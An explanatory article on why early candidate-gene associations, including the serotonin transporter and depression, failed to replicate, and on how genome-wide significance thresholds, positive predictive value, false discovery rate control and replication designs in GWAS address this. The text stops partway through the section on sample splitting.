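# Replication built into genome-wide association studies, and whether the design can work for AI-generated hypotheses

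## Why early genetic associations failed to replicate

In a genetic association study, researchers compare the DNA of people with and without a disease and look for genetic variants that are more common in one group. During the 1990s and early 2000s, they reported hundreds of links between variants and schizophrenia, diabetes, heart disease, depression and other conditions. Later studies confirmed few of them. Human geneticists then changed their methods. They searched the whole genome at once, required much stronger statistical evidence, pooled samples to reach tens of thousands of people, and came to expect each new finding to be confirmed in a separate group of people before it was reported. This last practice has lately drawn interest outside genetics because AI systems can generate hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. Whether it would help with those hypotheses depends a good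 deal on why the early genetic associations failed to replicate.

### Variants, associations and p-values

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. The most common kind is the SNP, a single-letter position where some people have an A, for example, and others have a C. Everyone has two copies of nearly every position, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of the version under study.

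An association is a statistical link between a variant and a disease or trait. Suppose the A version makes up 24% of the copies in patients and 20% of the copies in healthy people. Researchers usually express such a difference as an odds ratio, which here is about 1.26. This means each copy of A is associated with about 26% higher odds of disease, while a ratio of 1 would mean no link. A can be linked to the disease without causing it. It may only be near a variant that does cause it, since neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, which produces a correlation called linkage disequilibrium. Or A may be more common in an ancestral group that has more of the disease for some other reason, a problem called population stratification.

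A sample can also show a difference like this by luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variant and the disease had no connection. Most fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. That threshold is tolerable for a single, well-motivated question, but someone who tests a hundred variants unrelated to the disease should expect about five significant results, all false.

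Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. For the difference in the example, a study of 200 patients and 200 healthy people has a power of about 28%, so it would miss the effect nearly three times in four. To reach 80%, the usual target, it would need about 840 people in each group.

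Until the mid-2000s, nobody could afford to test the whole genome. At around half a dollar per measurement, testing 500,000 SNPs would have cost a quarter of a million dollars per participant. Researchers instead ran candidate-gene studies, which test one or a few variants picked because a biological theory suggests they matter. A genome-wide association study (GWAS), by contrast, tests hundreds of thousands to millions of variants without choosing among them beforehand. In 1992, a candidate-gene study led by the French psychiatrist Marc-Antoine Crocq linked schizophrenia to a variant in the gene for the dopamine D3 receptor. The gene was a plausible candidate because drugs for schizophrenia act on dopamine receptors. The Scientist's *Wrong First Impressions* (2004) used Crocq's experience to illustrate how often the first study of a gene fails to settle the question.

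### The reviews of 2001 to 2003

Joel Hirschhorn, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues reviewed the candidate-gene literature in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) and found more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these three or more times, and only six had replicated consistently, meaning in at least 75% of the studies. Hirschhorn named the six in a 2004 lecture, *Complex traits*. They include the ε4 form of the APOE gene in Alzheimer's disease, a variant of the insulin gene in type 1 diabetes, and a deletion in the gene CCR5 that affects HIV infection. In most of these cases, the gene has a direct biological link to the disease. HIV uses the CCR5 protein to get into cells, and another gene on the list, which is involved in clotting, is associated with deep vein thrombosis.

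A real effect can fail the 75% criterion if the studies are too small. With a power of 30%, it would come out significant in only about 30% of many repeated studies. The share of the 166 associations that were real could therefore be higher than the under 4% implied by the six that met the criterion. Researchers had seen 91 of the other 160 at least once more after the first report, but a single further success among several attempts could be luck.

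A year earlier, John Ioannidis and colleagues had pooled 370 studies of 36 associations. Weitzman's *Studying disease associations* (2001) reports that in 39% of the associations, the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain, and the first study tended to show a stronger effect than later ones. Some first studies erred in the other direction. A chart that The Scientist adapted from the group's work shows eight associations in which the first study differed from later ones by more than chance would explain, and another eight in which the first study found no significant effect but the pooled evidence eventually did.

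The best evidence that some early associations were real came in 2003 from Lohmueller and colleagues, a team that included Hirschhorn. They picked 25 associations with conflicting results, including nine for type 2 diabetes and six for schizophrenia. They excluded the original positive reports and analyzed only the 301 follow-up studies. If none of the associations were real, about 5% of the follow-ups, or 15 studies, should have reached a p-value below 0.05 by chance. According to Hirschhorn, 59 did, and 47 of those pointed in the same direction as the original report. The probability of such an excess by chance is below 10⁻¹⁴.

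Hirschhorn thought it improbable that journals had created the excess by publishing successes and leaving out failures, because that would require 40 to 80 unpublished studies for each association. He also doubted that ancestry differences were responsible, because the associations had appeared in studies that used relatives as controls or in several ethnic groups. The excess came from 11 of the 25 associations. For eight of those 11, the follow-up studies taken together confirmed the first report, always with a modest effect that less than doubled the risk.

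One association that held up despite conflicting studies involved PPARG, a gene in which one version of a variant seems to protect against type 2 diabetes. The pooled studies included more than 20,000 copies of the gene and gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. Sometimes, then, the first report was right and the follow-up studies were too small to detect the effect.

The 2003 team concluded that a sizable fraction of reported associations, though less than half, were probably correct. That fraction may be too high for the literature as a whole. The 25 associations averaged a dozen follow-up studies each, and associations that people keep testing are presumably more likely to be correct than the hundreds that nobody tested again.

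The same data show one reason for the confusion, since the first positive report overestimated the effect in 24 of the 25 cases. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hirschhorn compared it to an auction, where bidders' guesses scatter around the true value and the highest guess wins. In a small study, only estimates that happen to be large reach statistical significance, so the significant estimates are too large on average. A second team that bases its sample size on the published estimate will then recruit too few people and may well miss a real effect.

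### The serotonin transporter and depression

In depression research, the mix of positive and negative results had a different explanation, which took much longer to settle. Genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in depression, according to twin studies. In the 1990s, biological theory tied the illness to serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. This made the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells, an obvious candidate. Next to that gene lies 5-HTTLPR, a repeated stretch of DNA that comes in a short and a long form. The short form lowers the gene's activity in laboratory tests, and the difference in length made the variant easy to measure with the technology of the time. Early studies reported promising links between the variant and depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results.

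In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported, from a sample of about 850 young New Zealanders, that stressful life events raised the risk of depression more in people with the short form than in people without it. Geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction, meaning that the variant matters only, or mainly, in certain circumstances. On this account, the earlier studies had disagreed because they ignored stress. The idea was attractive and plausible. *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (Dick and colleagues, 2015) describes exponential growth in such studies over the following decade, along with "more controversy and less clarity" than almost any other topic had produced.

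*Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers published between 2002 and 2015, found that about 67–83% of studies reported significant interactions between genes and environment, whatever kind of environment they examined. The share also did not seem to depend on which of 34 candidate genes they examined. The review described the high share as consistent with a theory of social susceptibility, but allowed that publication bias may have contributed. A success rate that stays the same across genes looks more like a result of how the genes were tested. About 70% of the papers also relied on samples that appeared in other reports, so many apparent confirmations were not independent.

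*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier review of 103 gene-by-environment studies published between 2000 and 2009, which had a median sample of 345 people. In that review, 96% of novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replication attempts that found nothing also had larger samples than the ones that succeeded. If the effects were real, one would expect the larger studies to be more likely to detect them.

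Meta-analyses of the 5-HTTLPR question also disagreed. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* describes two early ones, of five and 14 studies, that found no interaction with stressful events. Later, larger meta-analyses did find one. In 2014, Sharpley and colleagues combined the p-values of 81 studies and got 9 × 10⁻⁷. In 2018, Bleys and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.18 from 51 studies with 51,449 participants. But a collaborative project that same year found no interaction in its main analysis of 21,135 people, with an odds ratio of 1.05 (uncertainty range 0.91 to 1.21). *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 review of reviews, lists these results side by side.

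Unlike the others, the collaborative project published its plan years before its result, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues, 2013), and then used original data from each participating group. These two steps avoided most of the selection problem in meta-analyses of published results, which can only be as good as the selection of results that reached print. The project's answer therefore deserves more weight than those of the opposing meta-analyses, even though their totals are larger.

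### The test of 18 candidate genes

Border and colleagues extended the question beyond one gene. They searched the medical literature for genes that researchers had tied to depression in at least ten papers between 1991 and 2016, and found 18. For 16 of these, one variant dominated the research. They then preregistered their main analysis, publicly filing the plan before carrying it out. They tested the genes in two collections, UK Biobank and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, with between 62,138 and 443,264 people depending on the analysis. UK Biobank had not measured repeat variants such as 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred them from neighbouring SNPs, using two other datasets that contained both.

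The researchers defined depression in eight ways, including a lifetime diagnosis, the severity of current symptoms and the number of episodes. To test for interactions, they used five measures of adversity, among them childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood and a score for neighbourhood deprivation. A result had to reach a p-value of 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003, to count as significant. This threshold was deliberately lenient, because it corrected for the 16 variants but not for the eight outcomes or the 32 interaction tests on each variant.

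Even so, only one of more than 120 main effects passed the significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about 0.4. That effect was for a variant in the gene COMT, which was associated with a difference of under 2% in the score for current symptoms. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would require more than 100,000 people. No interaction passed, including the one between 5-HTTLPR and childhood trauma, which had an odds ratio of 0.988 and a p-value of 0.914. At the level of whole genes, only the dopamine receptor gene DRD2 showed a link, and in only one of the two collections. As a group, the 18 genes showed no stronger link than the rest of the genome.

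As a check on the method, the team also looked in UK Biobank for the 16 strongest results from a GWAS of depression. Three replicated at the same threshold. The team had expected between two and seven because the effects are so small.

Defenders of the original hypotheses argued, in part before the 2019 study, that studies achieve large samples by measuring stress crudely. They said that questionnaires about bad events from years ago measure stress much less accurately than trained interviewers or official records do. The early literature gave this some support. Of 24 studies of 5-HTTLPR and stressful life events available by the summer of 2009, eight found no effect or the opposite effect, and all eight had measured stress by questionnaire. But seven of the 16 positive studies had also used questionnaires. The eight negative studies were also larger, with a median of about 1,250 participants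 against about 530, so false positives in small samples explain the pattern at least as well as bad measurement does.

Border and colleagues anticipated the objection that poor measurements had hidden real effects, and tested it by simulation. They created data with an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of detecting it, then added errors to the measurements. In the most extreme version, they decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic exposures by coin toss. The analysis still found the effect almost every time. The real data also showed that the measurements were good enough to detect some effects. Every measure of adversity had a large effect on depression in the expected direction, and childhood trauma raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 65%.

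Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues objected in *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*. They cited an estimate that questionnaires capture only 16% of the variance in interview measures of stress, which is worse than the simulations had assumed. They also argued that large samples average away random error but not systematic error, and that different kinds of stress may interact with the same variant in opposite directions. For example, conflict with another person might harm carriers of a variant while some other misfortune did not, and a study that combined the two could miss a real effect.

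Border, Johnson, Evans and Keller answered the first point in *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019). They used the 16% figure in their simulations for the measures of both depression and stress, and still had more than 90% power to detect interactions with an odds ratio as small as 1.26, which is modest for this literature. To the second point, they replied that opposing interactions would nearly always produce either an overall effect of the variant or a difference in how widely depression scores spread among people with different versions of it, and they found neither.

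This refutes the claim that made the field famous. That claim included childhood maltreatment, which UK Biobank recorded, and the claimed effect was large enough to show up in fewer than a thousand New Zealanders. A small interaction with recent interpersonal stress could still exist, and nobody has tested for one in 100,000 people with stress measured by interview.

The defence fits a pattern that Border and colleagues describe, in which each round of failed replications led to a more complicated hypothesis: first a direct effect of the gene, then an effect that depended on stress, then one that depended on the type of stress. For example, *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events*, a 2016 study of people in Budapest and Manchester, found only a weak interaction between 5-HTTLPR and all life events together, which was not significant after correction for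 the number of tests. It found a strong interaction with financial difficulties alone. Such a refinement may be true, but a researcher who divided a null result into enough parts would also find an interaction like this by chance.

### Four causes

The candidate-gene literature failed for several reasons at once, and they call for different remedies.

One reason is that most of the hypotheses were unlikely to begin with. Hirschhorn made a rough estimate of the odds. He assumed that a disease has 300 plausible genes with 12 independent variants each, or 3,600 candidates, and that these include half of all the variants that really affect the disease. The chance that any given candidate is real is then between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, compared with between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a variant picked at random. On his assumptions, biological theory improved the odds about a hundredfold,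 but they were still so low that a lone p-value of 0.05 was "probably, or nearly certainly, a false association". A single small study could not overcome such odds, however carefully it was done. In depression, theory seems to have helped even less, since the 18 favoured genes did no better than other genes.

Small samples hid real effects, as with PPARG, and made significant results less trustworthy. The strongest single signal in a large GWAS of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044, and Border and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to detect it with 80% power at the 0.05 level. For 345 people, the median in the review of gene-by-environment studies, the same calculation gives a power of about 6%. A variant with no effect would come out significant 5% of the time, so a study of that size could hardly tell the two apart. About one in five of its significant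 results for the real variant would also point in the wrong direction. Detecting interactions requires even larger samples.

Flexible analysis was a separate problem, because it raises the number of false positives at any sample size. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 systematic review, lists its usual forms: testing several outcomes, coding the genotype in different ways, and analysing subgroups. The field had few shared rules to limit these choices, and *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* cites the lack of community-wide standards as one reason for the problems with candidate-gene studies. Some researchers even counted an association with a different variant in the same gene as a replication.

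The tables in the 2019 depression study show how easily such freedom can produce a publishable result. Each of the 16 variants went through 32 interaction tests, and nine had at least one p-value below 0.05. The smallest value for 5-HTTLPR was 0.041, for an interaction between neighbourhood deprivation and the number of depressive episodes. A team with the same data, no preregistered plan and a plausible explanation involving poverty could have published that result. Similar papers could have been written about the other eight variants, each using data from tens of thousands of participants.

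Selective publication explains the rest, and the 96% figure is the clearest sign of it. Studies cannot reach significance more often than their power allows, even if every hypothesis they test is true. With samples of a few hundred and realistic effect sizes, most results would be null if all of them were published. Either journals or authors were leaving out null results, or authors kept analysing their data until the results became significant. Flexible analysis and selective publication are hard to tell apart from the published papers alone, since both produce a literature of mostly positive results.

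They also made it harder to correct errors in the usual way, by waiting for other researchers to check. Later teams did publish enough failed replications to bring the replication rate down to 27%. But new positive findings and new versions of the hypothesis kept appearing alongside these failures, and the meta-analyses that should have settled the matter drew on the same selected papers. The test of the 18 genes came sixteen years after the New Zealand report. By Border and colleagues' count, candidate-gene research on depression did not become less popular in that time.

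## Setting the significance threshold for a genome-wide search

The usual threshold of 0.05 would be useless in a search of the whole genome. If a GWAS tested one million variants and none were associated with the disease, about 50,000 would have a p-value below 0.05. Human geneticists instead use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million, and call a result that passes it genome-wide significant. This threshold is usually derived from the number of tests. It can also be derived from the odds that any given variant matters, a less familiar approach that explains more of what happened once researchers began to apply such thresholds.

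### One million tests

The simplest way to allow for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate one is willing to accept for the whole study by the number of tests. Geneticists usually accept a 5% chance of getting even one false positive in the entire search. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. For one million independent tests, the correction gives

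0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

At this threshold, a search of a million irrelevant variants produces 0.05 false positives on average, so about one such search in twenty would produce at least one.

The figure of a million tests comes from Risch and Merikangas. Their 1996 paper, *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, proposed searching the genome for associations before anyone had the technology to do it. Geneticists then relied mostly on linkage analysis, which checks whether siblings with the same disease share a stretch of DNA more often than chance would predict. This had worked for Huntington's disease but not for schizophrenia or diabetes, where each gene has a modest effect. Risch and Merikangas assumed 100,000 genes with five variants in each, and counted both versions of every variant, for a million tests. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, such a search would have a 95%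 chance of producing no false positives, the same as a typical linkage study.

They also showed that a threshold this strict was practical. For a common variant that raises the risk by half with each copy, linkage analysis would need about 18,000 families with two affected siblings, while an association study at 5 × 10⁻⁸ would need 949 affected children and their parents.

Several of the inputs were wrong. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Counting both versions of a variant also counts the same comparison twice, because if one version is more common in patients, the other must be less common. For the two-sided tests that researchers use today, the proposed threshold would be 1 × 10⁻⁷. Researchers kept the original threshold because later estimates, made in different ways, happened to be close to it.

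### The effective number of tests

Those later estimates had to account for linkage disequilibrium. If ten neighbouring SNPs always occur together, testing them all gives the same p-value ten times and only one opportunity for a false positive. If they are only partly correlated, the ten tests count as somewhere between one and ten independent tests. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false positive as the study's correlated tests. Thomas, Casey and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, put the number of common variants at about five million and the effective number of tests at about one million in people of European descent. Because of this correlation, a study can also add millions of variants inferred from their neighbours without needing a much stricter threshold.

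One way to estimate the effective number of tests was to measure a small part of the genome very densely and scale up. In 2005 the International HapMap Consortium, which charted linkage disequilibrium in several populations, did the dense measurement in ten regions. It estimated that testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters was equivalent to 150 independent tests in people of European descent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* scales this up to 900,000 to a million tests for a genome of three billion letters. In *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008), Pe’er, Yelensky and Altshuler also used HapMap data and estimated a million tests for Europeans and two million for Africans.

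Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, took the opposite approach and started from sparse data on the whole genome. They took 2,989 British people from the control groups of a large GWAS, randomly labelled half of them "cases" and the rest "controls", and tested about 359,000 SNPs. Because the labels were random, any association was due to chance. They recorded the smallest p-values and repeated this 10,000 times with new labels. In 5% of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so that is the right threshold for that set of SNPs. It corresponds to about 228,000 effective tests.

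However, the set did not cover all common variation. To estimate the effective number of tests for a complete set, Dudbridge and Gusnanto discarded SNPs at random, recorded how the effective number grew with SNP density, and fitted a curve that levels off. It levelled off at about 693,000 tests for the whole genome, which gives a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ (uncertainty range 6.3 to 8.9 × 10⁻⁸). This was a long extrapolation, since according to the curve even 1.9 times as many SNPs would yield only half of the 693,000 tests. The range also reflects only the randomness of the procedure, not uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Still, the result is within a factor of 1.5 of the HapMap estimates, and they concluded that any p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ was convincing in a Western population.

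Simulations like this take a lot of computing, but shortcuts can be very inaccurate. Dudbridge and Gusnanto got about 33,000 effective tests from a formula based on the correlations between SNPs, compared with 228,000 from the simulation. A threshold based on the formula would allow about seven times as many false positives as intended.

They also argued that the threshold should reflect the whole genome even if a study tests only part of it. If a researcher picks one SNP at random, tests it and gets a p-value of 0.05, there are no multiple tests to correct for, but the result is almost certainly a fluke because there was no reason to expect that SNP to matter. On this view, the number of tests is a stand-in for how unlikely each hypothesis was before it was tested. This is convenient in genetics, where the genome is finite, but less so in fields where nobody can count the hypotheses in advance.

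### The odds that a variant matters

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of more than 50 British research teams, built its threshold on those odds directly. In 2007 it published the largest GWAS up to that time, which compared about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases with 3,000 shared controls. The consortium rejected the idea of correcting for the number of tests. It assumed instead that the genome has about a million independent regions and that a study could detect perhaps ten genes for a given disease. The odds against any particular region are then about 100,000 to 1. A positive result changes these odds as follows:

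odds after the result = odds before × power / threshold

Dividing the power by the threshold shows how many times more likely a real association is to pass than a false one. With a power of 50% and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a real association is a million times more likely to pass, so starting odds of 100,000 to 1 against an association being real become 10 to 1 in favour once it passes. The consortium considered that good enough and adopted this threshold, which is ten times as lenient as the one that later became standard. It acknowledged that its starting odds could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

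By early 2008, researchers had replicated ten of the 11 new associations from the consortium that they had tested, about what one would expect at odds of 10 to 1. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reports that virtually all of the 21 main associations have since replicated. Dudbridge and Gusnanto pointed out that if the aim were to avoid even a single false positive, one failure in 11 would make the whole study a failure, yet geneticists regarded it as a great success. It seems that in practice they wanted good odds on each finding. The consortium may also have been lucky. Only three of its 21 associations had p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁸, so a stricter threshold would have produced nearly the same list.

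Power matters as much as the threshold here, although the Bonferroni calculation doesn't include it. If two studies report the same p-value for variants that are equally common, the finding from the larger study is more likely to be true. A study with a tenth of the power would need a threshold ten times as strict to get the same odds that a finding is true. The consortium remarked that small studies tended to use more lenient thresholds instead.

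### Positive predictive value

The same reasoning gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true. If π is the share of tested variants that have a real association and α is the threshold, then

PPV = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of associations passing the threshold that are real. Suppose a GWAS makes a million independent tests and 100 of the associations are real. With a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, it finds 80 real associations and about 50,000 false ones (5% of the other 999,900 variants). The PPV is 0.16%, so about one in 600 findings is real. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 10% power, it finds ten real associations and an expected 0.05 false ones, for a PPV of 99.5%.

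These two cases describe different studies, because with the same sample size, the stricter threshold would reduce power to far below 10%. The table shows how many people the stricter threshold requires, relative to a study with 80% power at 0.05.

| Threshold | Relative sample size | Power | True findings | Expected false findings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 80% | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.16% |
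| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 | 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 99.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 | 80% | 80 | 0.05 | 99.9% |

A small study with a strict threshold will therefore usually find nothing. In the earlier example of 24% against 20%, the strict threshold raises the number of people needed in each group from 840 to about 4,200. This is largely why geneticists had to pool their samples.

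The formula also applies to candidate genes. At the favourable end of Hirschhorn's estimate, 1 in 100 candidates is real. Even then, and with 80% power, which few of the early studies had, a p-value below 0.05 has a PPV of only 14%. All these figures count only errors due to chance. A flaw in the data, such as a difference in how two laboratories processed the samples, can produce p-values far below any threshold.

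### What strictness costs

With 10% power, the study in the example misses 90 of the 100 real associations. Actual studies have missed a similar proportion. In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) compared early studies of several traits with the largest later study of each, which they treated as the truth. An early study of height, with about 134,000 people, found 157 regions at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The later study, with about 694,000 people, confirmed all 157 but found 1,100 regions in total. For body mass index, the early study found 22 of the 724 regions that the later one found.

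A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would have added 61 regions for height, of which 60 were real by this measure. This somewhat overstates the lenient threshold's accuracy, because the later study included the people from the earlier one, so a chance finding in the first could carry over into the second. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulations, in which they knew which regions were real. In simulated studies of more than 120,000 people, 90% to 93% of the extra regions were real. In studies of cholesterol and other blood fats with about 20,000 people, the figure was 77% to 87%.

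Smaller samples produced a larger share of false findings, as the consortium's formula predicts. In simulated studies of body mass index with 8,816 people, 17% of the findings were false even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and 45% were false at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each study found an average of only 0.2 true regions at the stricter threshold, so even a tiny number of false ones made up a sizable share.

In a 2012 paper, Panagiotou and Ioannidis searched a catalogue of published GWAS for borderline associations, which had p-values between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 × 10⁻⁷ and so had just missed the threshold. They found 34 and obtained data from later studies for 26. Once they added these data, 19 of the 26 (73%) passed 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the other seven were all false, the share of false findings among borderline associations would be 27%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. Some of the seven may yet turn out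 to be real, but for five of them the p-value had risen above 10⁻⁶, as one would expect of a false positive as data accumulate.

Panagiotou and Ioannidis suggested that the threshold might be relaxed somewhat. Whether that makes sense depends on the consequences of a false positive. A finding with a three-in-four chance of being real is well worth testing in another sample, but is a poor basis for years of laboratory work on one gene. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend 5 × 10⁻⁸ before expensive steps such as breeding an animal model, but consider 5 × 10⁻⁷ reasonable in large studies for analyses that look for patterns across many genes, where a few false positives do little harm.

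Researchers can also miss fewer real associations by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The most common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For a target of 5%, the limit is 0.05 times the rank, divided by the number of tests. Researchers find the largest p-value that is below its limit and accept the results for it and all smaller p-values. With a million tests, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the first result, the same as Bonferroni, but 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the hundredth. The threshold is therefore less strict when the data contain many strong signals.

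In the early height data, this procedure found 351 real regions and two false ones, more than twice as many real ones as the fixed threshold. *Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control* applied the same 5% target to the consortium's data on type 1 diabetes and found 12 signals, of which only five passed a Bonferroni correction. The method was less dependable when there were few real signals to find. For LDL cholesterol, three of the 19 regions it selected in the early data were false, or 16% against a target of 5%, although the rate averaged 4% over many simulated studies. The procedure also has to be adapted to genetics, because a single real signal makes dozens of correlated neighbours significant. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the variants into regions and used only the strongest variant in each.

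The main drawback is that the error rate is an average over the whole list, and findings near the bottom are more likely to be false. In the simulations of HDL cholesterol, about 20% of all regions that passed 5 × 10⁻⁶ were false, compared with 40% of those that failed the stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Someone who wants to know about one particular gene needs the second figure. A fixed threshold also means the same thing from one paper to the next, which probably helps explain why it has remained the norm.

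### When 5 × 10⁻⁸ is too lenient

The threshold assumes common variants, European ancestry and one trait. African populations have weaker correlations between neighbouring variants, so the same stretch of DNA holds more independent tests. Pe'er and colleagues estimated two million, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Some teams calculate their own threshold, as *Role of Sex on the Genetic Susceptibility to Childhood Asthma* did for African American and Latino participants, but the result depends heavily on the method. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* removed correlated SNPs from a set of 7.5 million until about 432,000 remained, which gave a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is more lenient than the European standard, although the threshold for this population should probably be stricter. The removal rule was so strict that it discarded SNPs that still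 carried a good deal of independent information.

Rare variants raise the number of tests much further. Sequencing reads the whole genome instead of a preselected set of positions, so it finds enormous numbers of rare variants, which correlate only weakly with their neighbours. Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, cites proposed thresholds from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁹, depending on ancestry, variant frequency and how researchers measured the variants. Researchers often test rare variants in groups, such as all those within a window of DNA. Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, note that the correlation between such tests probably depends on the size of the windows, how much they overlap and which statistic is used, so no single threshold is correct.

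Studies of many traits multiply the number of tests again. One team that Huffman discusses analysed how heart rate responds to exercise and used a threshold of 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by six. *Rare copy-number variants as modulators of common disease susceptibility* examined deletions and duplications of DNA, which amounted to only 6,633 effective tests, so its threshold for one disease was a more lenient 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing that by 61, for 60 diseases and a measure of overall disease burden, lowered it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

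On the odds-based view, testing more traits doesn't lower the PPV if each additional trait has a similar proportion of real associations, because true and false findings then increase together. Rare variants are harder to handle because there are far more of them to test, and power is low because few people carry each one.

Current practice is inconsistent. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, kept the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold for all single variants, including rare ones, and found 33,123 associations across 834 traits. With a million effective tests per trait, chance would account for about 42 of these, too few to matter much. But if the strictest proposal that Huffman cites is right, sequencing data contain about 50 million effective tests per trait, and chance would account for about 2,100. Most of those would involve rare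 variants, as do most of the 3,991 associations that sequencing found but older methods had not found in the same people.

For tests that combine the rare variants in a gene, Carss and colleagues used a threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁸ and checked by permutation that it was strict enough. They tested about 19,000 genes against 751 traits. A Bonferroni correction for the genes alone would have given 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, so this threshold also allows for the number of traits, unlike their threshold for single variants. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, which used the same sequencing data for 74 traits, required 2.18 × 10⁻¹¹ for a single rare variant. That corresponds to about 2.3 billion tests and is about 2,300 times as strict as Carss and colleagues' threshold for the same kind of variant.

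## Choosing between a separate cohort, a split sample and one combined analysis

A strict threshold protects a GWAS only against chance. To learn whether an association also appears in other people, researchers need data they didn't use in the search. They can recruit more people, which costs money, or hold back some of the people they already have, which makes the search less powerful.

Researchers also have to decide whether to test the second group alone or combine it with the first in a joint analysis, a single test of all the evidence. This decision is separate from the choice of where the second group comes from, but people debating replication in genetics often treat the two as one.

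### What each design protects against

The most demanding design uses a separately recruited cohort, in which other researchers usually enrolled the participants and another laboratory measured their DNA. Thomas and colleagues argue that true replication requires more than a second random sample from the same population, studied with the same methods. A separate cohort can expose errors peculiar to the first study. This matters because common variants usually change the odds of a disease by less than 50%, and subtle biases can produce differences of about that size, as Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis point out in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2009). The second cohort also gives an estimate of the effect without the winner's curse, since nobody selected the variant for its result there.

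Early work on type 2 diabetes shows what a difference in study design can reveal. Three large studies, including one by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, exchanged their strongest results before publication. One of the consortium's best signals, in a gene called FTO, was inconsistent across the three because one of the other studies had chosen patients and controls with similar body mass index, which removed any difference due to obesity. FTO affects diabetes through body weight, and it became the first gene with a robustly replicated link to obesity. If the consortium had instead split its own sample, both halves would probably have shown the association with diabetes, without the inconsistency that pointed to body weight.

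A separate cohort may be too expensive or may not exist. For a rare condition such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, the first GWAS may use nearly all the available DNA samples. A failure to replicate in a second cohort can also be hard to interpret. Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008) warned in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* that researchers should not always expect even a true association to replicate.

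A team without a second cohort can divide its own data at random, search one part and test the results in the other. This adds no recruitment costs. It protects against chance findings, and against flexible analysis if nobody looks at the second part until the search is finished. But participants in both parts were recruited and measured in the same way, so an error in recruitment or measurement can affect both parts.

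Splitting also reduces power. Thomas and colleagues note that requiring a p-value below α in both halves is less powerful than requiring one below α² in the whole sample. For example, a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the whole sample corresponds to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, its square root, in each half. A real variant with a 67% chance of passing in the whole sample has a 68% chance of passing in each half, but only a 47% chance of passing in both. In a single analysis, a very strong result in one half can make up for a mediocre result in the other.

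The split can be uneven. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) describes a way to choose the proportions for studies that compare matched pairs of people. Researchers simulate many datasets that resemble their own, try every split from 1% to 99% on each, and then divide the real data using the split that gave the highest power.

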